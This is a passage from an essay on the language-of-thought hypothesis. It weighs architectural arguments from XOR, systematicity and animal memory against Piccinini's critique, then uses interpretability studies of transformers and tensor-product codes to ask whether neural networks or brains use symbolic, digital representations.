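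Chalmers accepts that thoughts have sentence-like structure. His main objection is to a further claim, which he finds in Fodor's 1975 book, that the basic units of representation are also the basic units of computation. In a typical neural network, a pattern across many units represents Biden, say, while each step of the computation works on single units that represent nothing so definite. He thinks that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have defended only the claim about structure. They answer that at least four of their properties concern how representations combine to yield new ones, and that this combining is a kind of computation even if a network carries it out at a lower level. This answer is enough for what Piccinini calls Computational LOT, but it does not meet Chalmers's objection, because it allows the basic steps of the computation to operate on something other than symbols.

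Asked whether the six properties are what makes something a LOT or only signs of some deeper mechanism, the three authors write that "we just don't know what we think". If the properties are enough, a neural network with no recognisably symbolic machinery could have a LOT. The three are also cautious about logical operators, the property most distinctive of the Classical picture. *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought* (2022), which they wrote with others, describes the evidence for such operators in perception as thin and leaves open whether any nonhuman species uses quantifiers.

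Failures of reasoning are no easier to interpret. Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that people find rule-based reasoning much harder than they should if logical operators underlie most of their thinking. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute these failures to the way the mind stores and uses beliefs rather than to the format of the beliefs. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues add in *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought alone Make a Complete Game* that a LOT would have to work with graded systems for recognising things and judging probability, and that these systems would usually mask its all-or-nothing character. They may be right, but graded systems can also produce sharp categories, so neither neat nor messy behaviour can establish whether the underlying code is digital.

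## Arguments that only a Classical architecture could do the job

Some defenders of the Classical view rely less on particular experiments than on what a machine would need to think. They pick something minds can do, argue that a rival kind of machine could not do it, and conclude that the brain is probably a Classical machine. Piccinini calls these architectural arguments and answers three of them, some much stronger than others.

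### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function (XOR) takes two inputs and gives the answer "yes" when exactly one of them is on. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of neural network cannot compute it. In this network, the inputs connect directly to an output unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t, computing XOR would require all of the following:

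- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so t ≥ 0.
- With only the first input on, the unit must fire, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second input on, it must also fire, so w₂ > t.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

If each weight is greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. So the sum would have to be both greater than t and not greater than t.

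As an argument for Classical LOT, the reasoning would go like this:

1. A Classical machine can compute XOR, as people can.
2. A network of this simple kind cannot.
3. Therefore people are probably Classical machines.

The conclusion does not follow, because a slightly larger network can compute XOR. One intermediate unit excites the output when at least one input is on, and another inhibits it when both are, so the output fires only when exactly one input is on. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943, 26 years before the theorem, that networks of idealised neurons could form logical circuits like this. Their circuits are digital but contain no sentences, so XOR does not require a language of thought of any kind.

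### Systematicity and productivity

Fodor and Pylyshyn had a better argument. Thought is productive, meaning that people can form indefinitely many new thoughts from a limited stock of parts. It is also systematic: anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. They put more weight on systematicity, because nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts and a critic can refuse to idealise that limit away. Their argument from systematicity has roughly these premises:

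1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its rearrangements.
2. In a Classical system the rearranged thoughts have the same parts, and the same process assembles them, so a thinker who can have one can have the other.
3. In an associative network, one unit can stand for "Ann loves Bob" without any unit standing for "Bob loves Ann".
4. Therefore the Classical theory is the better explanation of systematicity.

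Productivity supports the same conclusion. There are a million possible thoughts in which one of 100 people bears one of 100 relations to someone in the group. A Classical system needs 200 symbols and a rule for combining them to represent them all, while a network with a separate unit for each thought needs a million units.

Not all networks are like that, however. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, point out that connectionists had made many attempts to give networks structured representations, such as Smolensky's tensor products. A network that can bind Ann to the role of lover and Bob to the role of loved can just as easily bind them the other way round.

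In their 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and McLaughlin demanded more of connectionists. They accepted that a connectionist could build a systematic network, but said that the same connectionist could equally well build an unsystematic one. If all minds are systematic, they argued, a theory should explain why they have to be. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already said that a network that succeeded by using Classical constituents would merely implement a Classical architecture. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that researchers had offered quite a number of models in answer to the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether any of them met it. Experiments can show how well networks generalise in practice, but the demand for necessity concerns explanation, and it causes trouble for the Classical theory as well.

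The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa makes this case in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). A Classical machine could have a grammar in which every sentence consists of *Ann loves* followed by a name. Its sentences would have parts, and its processes could respond to those parts, but it couldn't represent that Bob loves Ann. To rule such machines out, the Classicist has to add an assumption about which grammar minds use. Astronomy offers the kind of comparison Aizawa draws on. Venus never strays far from the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy could accommodate this fact only by tying Venus's motion to the Sun's, whereas in Copernicus's system it follows from Venus's orbit being smaller than the Earth's. Aizawa argues that, by this standard, neither Classicists nor connectionists have explained systematicity.

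A Classicist could answer that the lopsided grammar is more complicated, since it has to distinguish names that can go first from names that can go second, so systematicity would be the default. This is an advantage over a network with one unit per thought, but Smolensky's network shares the advantage, because it would need extra machinery to prevent it from binding Bob to the role of lover. Systematicity is the default in both systems because they use the same parts in different roles, whether or not the coding is digital.

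### Dead reckoning and the sun

The memory argument comes from Randy Gallistel and Adam King's *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). Piccinini summarised it in an early review, *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), in roughly these steps:

1. Many cognitive functions, including insect navigation, require a read/write memory, in which the brain can store a value and from which it can later retrieve that value for use in a computation.
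2. Neuroscience and connectionism, as they stand, have no room for such a memory.
3. The brain therefore probably stores this information in molecules such as RNA, rather than in the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons.
4. Neuroscientists should therefore adopt a digital computational theory of cognition.

The evidence for the first step is impressive. A desert ant looking for food wanders away from its nest along a winding path, and once it finds some, it heads straight home, even without landmarks. To do this it must use dead reckoning, which means keeping track of its position by adding up its own movements:

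new position = old position + velocity × time

If an ant leaves its nest and walks 30 metres east, 20 north and then 10 west, its running total goes from (30, 0) to (30, 20) to (20, 20), and the nest is about 28 metres to the southwest. At each step the ant needs the old total in a form it can add to. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, points out that this total must not decay. If it did, an ant that stood still would register itself as getting closer to home.

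Adding up movements also requires a fixed sense of direction. Many animals use the sun, but the sun moves, and its course depends on the latitude and the season. Bees learn the local course by observation. In experiments by Fred Dyer and Jeffrey Dickinson, incubator-raised bees that had seen the sun only in the late afternoon behaved as if it stood due east all morning and jumped to due west around noon. Bees seem to start with a built-in rough guess about the sun's course, which they adjust as they see the sun at different times of day. Since these sightings are hours apart, the brain has to keep the early ones until it can combine them with the later ones.

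A returning bee's waggle dance tells other bees the direction of food relative to the sun. When experimenters shut the hive for several hours after a dance, the bees that had watched it adjusted the angle they had seen to correct for the sun's movement. For example, if the sun was at a compass bearing of 120° and the dance indicated food 40° clockwise from it, the food was at 160°. If the sun has reached 190° when the hive opens, the bees must fly 30° anticlockwise from it. The dance did not specify that angle, so the bees must have combined what they saw with what they knew about the sun, either when they watched the dance or when they set off.

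### Thirty thousand caches

Western scrub jays store food in more than 30,000 places and recover it weeks or months later. In experiments by Nicola Clayton, Anthony Dickinson and colleagues, jays remembered what they had hidden in each place, when, and which other jay, if any, had been watching. They usually prefer worms to peanuts, but if enough time has passed for the worms to rot, they go to the peanuts first. To make that choice, a jay has to work out how long ago it hid the worms and compare that with how long worms last. If a dominant jay was watching, a jay that has stolen food before is likely to come back later and move its own food.

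When a jay hides a worm, it cannot know which of these facts it will need later or what it will have to compare them with. Gallistel argues that it therefore needs to store facts in a form that many later computations can use. He also estimates that there are around ten billion courses a jay might have to set from one cache to another. That seems to be a slip, since 30,000 starting points with 29,999 destinations each make about 900 million courses. But his point holds for the smaller number, because genes could not specify a separate circuit for each course, so the jay needs one way of subtracting positions that works for any pair.

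For example, the online textbook All About Circuits describes a memory chip that adds two four-bit numbers by looking up the answer. The two numbers have eight binary digits between them, so the table needs 2⁸ = 256 entries. A table for two 16-bit numbers would need 2³², or about 4.3 billion. An adder circuit can do the same sums with about 80 logic gates, because it works column by column, as children do on paper, and each of the 16 columns needs about five gates. For 32-bit numbers, the circuit would double in size, while the table would become about 4.3 billion times larger.

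Gallistel objects that many neural models of dead reckoning work like tables, with different neurons for each combination of values and a new table for each pair of variables. This is a good objection to those models, but a system can avoid tables without being digital. When two electric currents meet at a junction, the current that leaves is their sum, whatever their sizes. The components of an analog computer can also apply one operation to any input. The objection therefore supports the view that the brain uses compact, reusable operations, which may be digital or graded.

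### Whether synapses could do it

Gallistel gives two reasons for thinking that synapses cannot store facts in a readable form. The first is that, on the usual theory, a synapse's strength depends on how often two events have occurred together, how close in time they were and how intense they were. Many different histories can produce the same strength, so no later process can recover any one of these facts from it. The second is that the receiving neuron gets only the product of the synapse's strength and the incoming signal. If it receives 6, the strength could be 2 and the signal 3, or the reverse.

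A circuit can avoid the difficulty about products by always reading a synapse with a pulse of size 1, since the product is then the strength itself. Gallistel allows that the receiving neuron could work out the strength if information about the incoming signal reached it by another route. He also allows that banks of two-state synapses could in principle hold facts in binary code. He objects that the brain, as neuroscientists currently describe it, has no circuits for writing and reading such a code. So his second premise is a claim about the standard theory of synapses, and leaves open what synapses could do in a differently organised brain.

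Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*, agree that animals have to carry useful information forward in time, but deny that animals need addresses to find it. They favour associative memories, which retrieve a stored pattern when given a similar one, and they think it is useful for similar memories to blend. This is plausible when an animal has to recognise a landmark from a new angle, but less convincing when a jay has to keep the contents and age of one cache separate from those of thousands of others.

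Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, answers Gallistel and King with a working example, a network that Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues published in 2008. It has 36 neurons for compass headings and one whose activity represents speed. The network sends pulses to a column of 100 memory cells for the ant's current heading, and it sends them more often when the ant walks faster. Each pulse has a 5% chance of switching on any given cell in the column, and cells that are on stay on, so the number of active cells records how far the ant has gone in that direction. Another layer weighs the 36 totals against one another to find the overall direction of travel, and the nest lies the opposite way.

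On the recorded paths of real ants, the network's error was around 20°, comparable to the ants' own. The network has 5,151 neurons and 5,187 connections. The model that Gallistel and King criticised has more than two billion connections in one of its seven main parts, while an ant's whole nervous system has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The record of distance is rougher than Mole suggests. As a column fills up, more of the pulses reach cells that are already on, so the number of active cells rises more and more slowly, rather than in proportion to distance as Mole describes. If each pulse has a 5% chance of switching on a given cell, ten pulses would switch on about 40 cells on average, and twenty would switch on about 64 rather than 80.

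A more serious problem is that neurons are known to keep firing in this way for at most tens of seconds, while ants walk for tens of minutes. The network could pass the information around a loop, but Gallistel and King had shown why loops are unreliable. If a stored quantity loses 1% on each circuit and makes ten circuits a second, only 37% of it remains after ten seconds. Mole replies that the loop would not have to preserve a graded quantity, because each memory cell is either on or off. As long as a signal stays above the threshold, the next cell fires fully and restores it.

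This fix partly supports both sides. Familiar kinds of neurons can do dead reckoning without any undiscovered molecular memory, but Mole makes their memory last by making it all-or-nothing. That memory is still not a digital code in Piccinini's full sense, because the order of the active cells in a column doesn't matter, as it does for the digits in 134. The cells work like tally marks. Mole accepts that dead reckoning needs something like a read/write memory, and thinks more complex behaviour makes a better case for a new mechanism. The jays' behaviour seems to be such a case, since the ant network stores only one kind of information for one purpose.

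### The form the arguments share

Piccinini does not go through the details of each argument, though he recommends a 2019 critique of Gallistel and King by the philosopher Alex Morgan. He thinks that all three fail for the same reason, which is clear from their common form:

1. Classical LOT can explain some capacity C.
2. A non-Classical architecture M cannot explain C.
3. Therefore Classical LOT is the likely explanation of C.

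Even if M cannot explain C, some other non-Classical architecture might. The XOR argument fails for this reason, and Smolensky's network may show that the argument from systematicity does too.

A finite-state machine has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and input determine what it does next. Piccinini adds that because brains are finite, a large enough finite-state machine could match the capacities of any brain that has no outside memory, such as pencil and paper, to draw on. But there are many ways to build a finite-state machine. For example, a device that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of pulses needs only two states. It could be a wheel that makes half a turn at each pulse, an electronic switch, or a program that counts the pulses and divides by two. An observer who saw only the pulses and the reports could not tell which it was.

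Different architectures can therefore produce the same behaviour. Piccinini cites a 1978 paper by the psychologist John Anderson on whether people think in mental images or in propositions. Anderson argued that we cannot tell from behaviour alone, because a theorist can offset a change in the supposed representations by changing the processes that use them. Piccinini holds that this remains true even when a model matches people's reaction times and errors.

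However, finite-state equivalence is a weak relation. The 80-gate adder and the table with 4.3 billion entries compute the same function, but Gallistel's argument concerns the difference between them. He asks how a brain the size of a pinhead could do so much with so few parts and so little experience. Showing that some finite-state machine could produce the same behaviour doesn't answer that question. Piccinini's case depends mainly on his simpler point that nobody has ruled out every non-Classical architecture.

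### Three replies

Defenders can say they never meant to offer proofs. Scientists often infer the best available explanation without excluding every alternative, and Piccinini accepts that some proponents may have intended no more. The strength of the inference depends on how plausible the remaining alternatives are. Suppose someone initially gives Classical LOT a probability of 30%, M 30%, and all other architectures together 40%. Ruling out M raises Classical LOT to 30/70, or about 43%, which is still below 50%.

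Requiring an architecture to guarantee a capacity, not merely permit it, can strengthen the inference. If a Classical architecture guarantees C while the other surviving architectures produce it only half the time, observing C raises the probability of Classical LOT further, to 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. But Aizawa's lopsided grammar shows that Classical LOT doesn't guarantee systematicity either, and any architecture that uses the same parts in different roles will produce it more than half the time.

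The other reply is that talk of finite machines confuses competence, the abilities that a system's organisation gives it, with performance, which also depends on limits such as memory and attention. People lose track of a long multiplication in their heads but can finish it on paper using the same method. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a Classical machine can gain memory without any change to its rules, whereas giving a network more memory means adding units and connections, which makes it a different network. On this view, human competence is best described as that of a universal computer, which can carry out any program if it has enough memory, and universal computers process digital symbols.

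Piccinini answers that only strong Classical LOT, the least plausible version, includes a universal computer. He also argues that universality requires unlimited memory, the ability to store instructions as well as data, and the ability to let the instructions control what happens, but not digits. People who follow memorised verbal instructions have the last two abilities. As far as their behaviour shows, their brains could encode the instructions in graded form, in circuits that both store and process them. The example of paper also supports his view more than his opponents' view, because paper is an expandable digital memory outside the brain.

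### Constraints on any architecture

Piccinini says the arguments establish only that if Classical LOT is true, brains must contain the architecture it needs. In *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind* (Gallistel, 2018), Gallistel accepts that if memory consists of lasting changes in synapses, critics are right that neuroscience offers no evidence of physical symbols in the brain. Piccinini concludes that the Classical theory is false, while Gallistel concludes that neuroscientists are missing a mechanism. Gallistel compares them to Lord Kelvin, who insisted that the sun could not be as old as Darwin's theory required, because no process known to physics could have kept it hot for so long. The discovery of radioactivity then revealed a source of heat that Kelvin had not imagined. The comparison shows that behaviour can be a good reason to look for an unknown mechanism,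 but in Kelvin's case it took a discovery in physics to show that one existed.

The arguments also set requirements for any theory of the brain, Classical or not. The architecture it proposes must use the same parts in different roles and apply one operation to many inputs. It must also be able to record a fact after a single experience, store it for months if necessary, keep it distinct from thousands of similar facts, and make it available for purposes that did not exist when the animal learned it.

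Of the requirements, lasting storage comes closest to favouring digits. Correcting a stored value that has drifted requires working out what it should have been, which is easy when only a few values are permitted and hard when every value is. But an ant that can tolerate an error of 20° may manage with a graded memory that drifts slowly. The case for digital storage would be stronger if animals kept precise values for much longer than a graded memory in their brains could hold them steady.

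## What artificial neural networks show

Piccinini's simplest reply to the architectural arguments was that nobody has ruled out every non-Classical machine. Artificial neural networks give researchers possible examples of such machines to study. Researchers can train a network without building in sentences or rules of inference, then test what it can do. They can also record the activity of every unit, alter some of it and run the same input again, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

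### Practice at learning new words

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports the best-known recent test of whether networks can recombine familiar parts. Lake and Baroni taught 25 people an invented language whose words stood for coloured circles or ways of arranging them. For example, *dax* meant red, *wif* green and *lug* blue. *Blicket* put the second colour between two copies of the first, so *wif blicket dax* meant green, red, green. *Kiki* swapped whatever stood on either side of it, so *wif blicket dax kiki lug* meant blue, green, red, green. After studying 14 examples, participants interpreted ten new instructions and gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time.

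Networks trained in the ordinary way do badly at such tasks. In one standard test, a network that had seen *jump* only on its own failed on 99% of instructions such as *jump around right twice and walk thrice*. Lake and Baroni therefore had a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, practise learning new rules from examples. It completed 100,000 exercises, each with its own randomly generated rules, some examples and some questions. They then froze its connections and gave it the human task, whose rules they had kept out of the exercises. It was right 82.4% of the time, and the same kind of practice cut errors on the *jump* test to 0.22%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that, after similar practice, a network handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples and, like people, did better when related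 trials were grouped together.

The close match between 80.7% and 82.4% means little, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make people's typical mistakes about as often as people do. The best of ten trained versions made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. The network's failures in the standard tests are more informative. It got every answer wrong when the output had to be longer than any in training, or when the sentence had a new kind of structure.

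Woydt and Wüst (2025) conclude in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such training works, if at all, only within a very narrow set-up. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested the method in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* and found that the network did poorly on rules only slightly different from those it was trained on. For example, the training rules produced at most eight circles, so they included "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". The network also behaved unsystematically on many problems of the kind it was trained on.

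They also argue that no score could provide the required explanation of systematicity. A speaker who had memorised every sentence of a tiny language would use it perfectly, and so would one who had learned its grammar. Researchers have to examine how a network produces its answers to find out which speaker it resembles.

### What language models can do

Large language models provide much broader behavioural evidence. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that these models now do most of what psychologists had taken as signs of symbols in people. They combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. Even with GPT-2, a model from 2019, about two-thirds of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that did not occur in its training data.

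Later models do well on tasks traditionally associated with symbol manipulation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that fits on a single graphics processor. It was more than 96% accurate at arithmetic with mixed operations, at predicting the output of short Python programs, at putting sentences into the present tense and at turning them into questions. It scored 94% at turning active sentences into passive ones and 76% on syllogisms.

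Griffiths and colleagues conclude that behaviour of this kind no longer shows that people process symbols. Logic and grammar may describe the problems that people solve, while the processes that solve them resemble those of a network. This is a sound objection to inferring that people process symbols from what they can do. But a network that behaves like a symbol system may have become one, and its training encourages that. Language models learn from text, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems. Their input is also digital by Piccinini's definition, because the text is divided into tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed list) before it reaches them.

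### Tracing a variable

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers that each add something to it. Components called attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens. Researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on 17-line programs with lines like *k = 2*, *j = k* and *w = j*, each program followed by a question about the value of one variable. To find the value of *w*, the network has to go from *w* to *j*, *j* to *k* and *k* to 2, ignoring lines that lead elsewhere. These chains of assignments were up to four steps long. The trained network got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

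To find out how, they ran a program with a line such as *k = 2* and a copy with a different number, say *k = 7*, then moved parts of the second run's activity into the first. If the answer changes to 7, that activity carries the value. In most programs, the value moved along the chain from line to line through successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests a reusable operation. The researchers also found 10 dimensions of the residual stream that carried values and 26 that carried variable names. Swapping only those dimensions had the predicted effect 92% of the time for values and 87% for names.

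Early in training, the network simply picked the number on the first line, which was right surprisingly often. The finished network still used this shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and traced the chain otherwise. Its near-perfect scores did not reveal that it was using two methods.

Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, and it resembles one in that the network finds a value through a variable's name. But this memory lasts only while the network is processing the program, whereas a jay remembers its caches long after making them.

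Wu's network was trained only on its task. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks for variables in Llama3-70B, a general language model. The researchers gave the model pairs of examples like *dog cup dog* and *pen sky pen*, followed by *hat sun*. The right continuation is *hat*, because the first and third words match in each example. If the examples were *cup dog dog* and *sky pen pen*, the right continuation would be *sun*. The model was right 95% of the time with randomly chosen words.

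The researchers identified three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers represent each word's place in the pattern, in effect as A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which of these comes next, and heads in the late layers retrieve the corresponding word. *Dog cup dog* and *cup dog dog* end in the same word, but that word is an A in the first and a B in the second. Transplanting the early heads' activity at that word from one sequence to the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer, so the activity must carry the word's role as well as its identity. As the researchers switched off more heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were off.

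The A and B in these heads are not clean symbols, because the activity also varied with the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this variation could explain why a language model's reasoning, like people's, depends partly on its subject matter. If so, the variation affects later processing, and A and B are not digits. They may be digits if the variation does not affect later heads. The study measured the variation but did not test whether it affects later processing.

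The same question is open for Wu's network. By the end of training, its activity formed a separate cluster for each number, but nobody has checked whether a point's position within a cluster affects the answer. "Approximately discrete" is the safest description of both findings. The computer that runs a network stores its activity values digitally, but the network's own operations treat them as graded quantities.

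### Whether the design of transformers does the work

Transformers arguably have some Classical machinery built in, since attention, as Griffiths and colleagues note, resembles looking something up at an address in memory. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested how much this matters by training several kinds of network on a similar task with the patterns ABA and ABB. They exchanged the activity that marks a word as A for the activity that marks it as B, and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. This "flip rate" was 100% in both a standard transformer and a plain multilayer network with no attention.

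The training data mattered much more. The flip rate was zero with a vocabulary of 50 words and close to 100% with 500. In another test, some words appeared only as A or only as B during training, so a network could use the word itself as a clue. When all words were restricted in this way, transformers still solved nearly all problems of the familiar kind, but their flip rate was almost zero, compared with 98% when none were. Networks with equally good scores had therefore used different methods. Networks trained on small vocabularies did eventually develop the general method, but long after they had learned to answer correctly.

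If varied experience pushes networks of several designs towards reusable roles, that may explain why minds are systematic, since they all learn from varied experience. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept this explanation, because a mind that learned from monotonous data could then be unsystematic. The proposal also needs evidence from people or animals, and it is unclear how the marks for A and B work even in the plain network.

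### Codes designed to keep roles apart

These networks learned their own codes, but researchers had been designing such codes for decades. They started from the difficulty that if a network represents a sentence by adding up its words, the sum doesn't show who did what to whom. If *dog* is (1, 2), *bites* is (2, 0) and *man* is (3, 1), then *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* both come to (6, 3).

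Smolensky's tensor product method avoids this by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding the results. In this example, the biter role is (1, 0) and the bitten role is (0, 1). The example omits the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Each product is a small grid of numbers, written here row by row.

| | *Dog bites man* | *Man bites dog* |
|---|---|---|
| Biter | dog: (1, 0), (2, 0) | man: (3, 0), (1, 0) |
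| Bitten | man: (0, 3), (0, 1) | dog: (0, 1), (0, 2) |
| Sum | (1, 3), (2, 1) | (3, 1), (1, 2) |

The two sums differ. With these simple roles, the first column of each sum is the biter and the second is the one bitten.

The products quickly become large. If words and roles each have 500 numbers, one product has 250,000, and using that product as the filler of another role takes 125 million. Vector symbolic architectures, a family of related codes, can keep the size fixed. *Compositional neurosymbolic representations enable efficient active exploration* (Furlong, Dumont and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which circular convolution compresses the product back to the original length. For vectors of two numbers, binding (a, b) to (c, d) gives (ac + bd, ad + bc). With the words and roles above, dog as biter stays (1, 2) and man as bitten becomes (1, 3). Adding them gives (2, 5) for *dog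 bites man*, while *man bites dog* comes to (5, 2).

Compression makes the parts harder to recover. To find who was bitten in *dog bites man*, the system undoes the bitten role, which turns (2, 5) into (5, 2). The result points in almost the same direction as *man*, (3, 1), but differs slightly because some of *dog* is still mixed in. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when their directions match, and the result's cosine is 0.998 with *man* and 0.747 with *dog*. A system that compares the result with its stored words will pick *man*. This comparison turns a graded result back into one of finitely many items, much as a chip treats a range of voltages as a single digit. A brain that used such a code would be partly digital in Piccinini's sense, even if everything between one comparison and the next was graded.

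Chris Eliasmith, one of Furlong's co-authors, builds brain models from codes of this kind, which he calls semantic pointers. A semantic pointer is a compressed vector that stands for a richer representation and can be used to recover it. Spatial semantic pointers extend the method to continuous quantities such as position, and they reproduce activity patterns of brain cells that track an animal's place and heading. The same format can therefore represent both word-like items and map-like quantities. Furlong and colleagues used this format to choose actions in search and robotics problems, and ran part of the program on chips that imitate networks of neurons. This shows that neuron-like parts can carry out the operations, but it is not evidence about how animals choose.

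The assembly calculus, which Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts from simulated neurons. An assembly is a set of neurons in one brain area that tend to fire together and stand for one item. The neurons have random connections, which grow stronger when one neuron fires just after another, and only the most strongly driven neurons in an area fire at each step. These mechanisms are enough to produce operations on whole assemblies. *Project* creates a copy of an assembly in another area, and *merge* forms a new assembly with links to and from two existing ones. Merging *bites* with *man*, and the result with *dog*, builds a different structure from merging *bites* with *dog* and the result with *man*. The new assembly does not contain its parts, but its links can reactivate them. Although each neuron either fires or stays silent, assemblies can overlap, so here too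 the items are only approximately distinct.

### Role-filler products in ordinary language models

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks learn to use tensor products without being designed to. They gave GPT-OSS six tasks and, for each one, fitted an equation that adds up products of words and roles. They then replaced the model's vectors for the problem at every layer with vectors from the equation. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

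They also edited single items. Given *The spy helped the clever poet*, they subtracted the product for *clever* describing the object and added the product for *clever* describing the subject. The model then responded as if the spy, not the poet, were clever. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

The most important test for the Classical theory was whether the equation could predict the vectors for new combinations. The researchers fitted it again while withholding certain pairings of word and role, and it predicted the vectors for those pairings well above chance for nearly all the networks and tasks. Fodor and Pylyshyn had required that the same physical relation join the parts of an expression whatever the parts are, and a test of this kind can detect such a relation. They also required that the structure cause the behaviour, and the edits show that it does.

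The method has limits. The researchers had to supply the list of roles, so other descriptions might fit as well. The main vector symbolic codes are all special cases of the same equation, so a good fit cannot show which one a network uses. And the equation describes the vectors but does not explain how the network produces them.

### Rivals to the Classical theory or versions of it

Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that a network like GPT-OSS merely implements a Classical machine. Some of their opponents hoped that networks would let psychologists do without symbols. GPT-OSS is evidence against that hope, at least for tasks like arithmetic and grammar. McCoy and colleagues also reject the Classical reading, because one in ten edits to the network fails, which would not happen in an exact symbol system. They favour limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 view that networks closely approximate symbol systems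 without being exact ones.

The failed edits are weaker evidence than the researchers suppose, since some may have failed because the list of roles was slightly wrong. It matters more whether the departures from exact structure are noise or help the network perform its task. If they are noise, the network is an imperfect Classical machine, just as a faulty digital chip is still digital. If they help, perhaps by making the network sensitive to what is likely as well as what is grammatical, it is a different kind of machine.

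McCoy and colleagues see good reasons to think the departures are useful, but in their own results the departures look more like noise. Replacing the model's vectors with exact products barely lowered its scores. They also trained a second network to reconstruct a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. It succeeded 71% of the time with the original vectors and 96% of the time with vectors from the equation, although it had trained only on the originals. However, these tasks all suit symbols, and the departures might matter more when a model judges tone or plausibility.

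A better reason to doubt the Classical reading is that networks often fail on pairings they were not trained on. In one study, networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy's test of new combinations does not contradict this, because the researchers withheld those pairings from the equation but not from the network. A network may develop reusable codes only for combinations in its training, whereas a Classical system can handle other combinations without being trained on them.

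Whether GPT-OSS has a Classical language of thought also depends on whether the definition requires digits. It comes close to having one for these tasks by the 1988 definition, which does not mention digits, but Piccinini's definition requires them, so by that definition it is closer to having a Nonclassical one, unless later processing turns out to be unaffected by the variation within each category.

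### From networks to brains

A network that does something without built-in symbols is a counterexample to the claim that only a machine with built-in symbols could do it. But it is not evidence that brains work the same way, because many other mechanisms could do the same job. Li and Webb's small transformers solved nearly the same problem as Llama3-70B, and both began by marking words as A or B. Llama then used two further groups of attention heads to find the answer, while the small transformers rotated their vectors until the right word was in the position that determines the output. Because transformers can differ this much from each other, they are a poor guide to how the brain works.

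Language models also learn from far more language than people do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person encounters 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for a model, and models trained on the smaller amount are much less capable. A child would not encounter enough language to develop a code that emerges only after trillions of words.

McCoy and colleagues make no strong claims about brains, but they are optimistic that tensor products might describe them, because language models predict brain responses to language well and tensor products describe language models well. They acknowledge that the two sets of studies used different sentences. Another gap in the inference is that a model's vectors also carry information about topic, word frequency and much else, so the part that predicts brain responses may not be the part with symbolic structure.

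The networks are more useful as a source of predictions. If a brain uses role-filler products, the activity for *dog* as biter should differ from the activity for *dog* as bitten, and *man* should show the same kind of difference. An equation fitted to the activity for some role-filler pairings should predict the activity for the rest. Altering the activity that represents roles should also change who a person thinks did the biting, without changing which two individuals the thought is about.

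## Whether neural signals form a digital code

A computer running an artificial network stores every number in digits, however the network represents a sentence. The brain doesn't run on a digital computer, so if thoughts consist of digits, neurons have to produce them. The obvious candidate for a digit is the spike, the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal to one another. A neuron combines the excitation it receives and sends a full-sized spike along its output fibre if the total passes a threshold, but otherwise sends nothing. A spike therefore looks much like a 1 and its absence like a 0.

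### Spikes as logical values

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, turned this resemblance into a theory. They treated the firing of a neuron as a proposition that is true or false at a given moment, and divided time into steps as long as the delay at a synapse. A neuron's wiring can then be written as a logical formula. If either of two inputs can set off a cell, the cell fires when the first *or* the second fired one step earlier. If the cell needs both inputs, the formula uses *and* instead, and an inhibitory input adds *not*.

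Their main example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, while one that stays there just feels cold. Suppose that one neuron signals the sensation of heat and another the sensation of cold, and that they obey these rules:

hot at t = heat receptor at t − 1, or (cold receptor at t − 3 and not at t − 2)

cold at t = cold receptor at t − 2 and at t − 1

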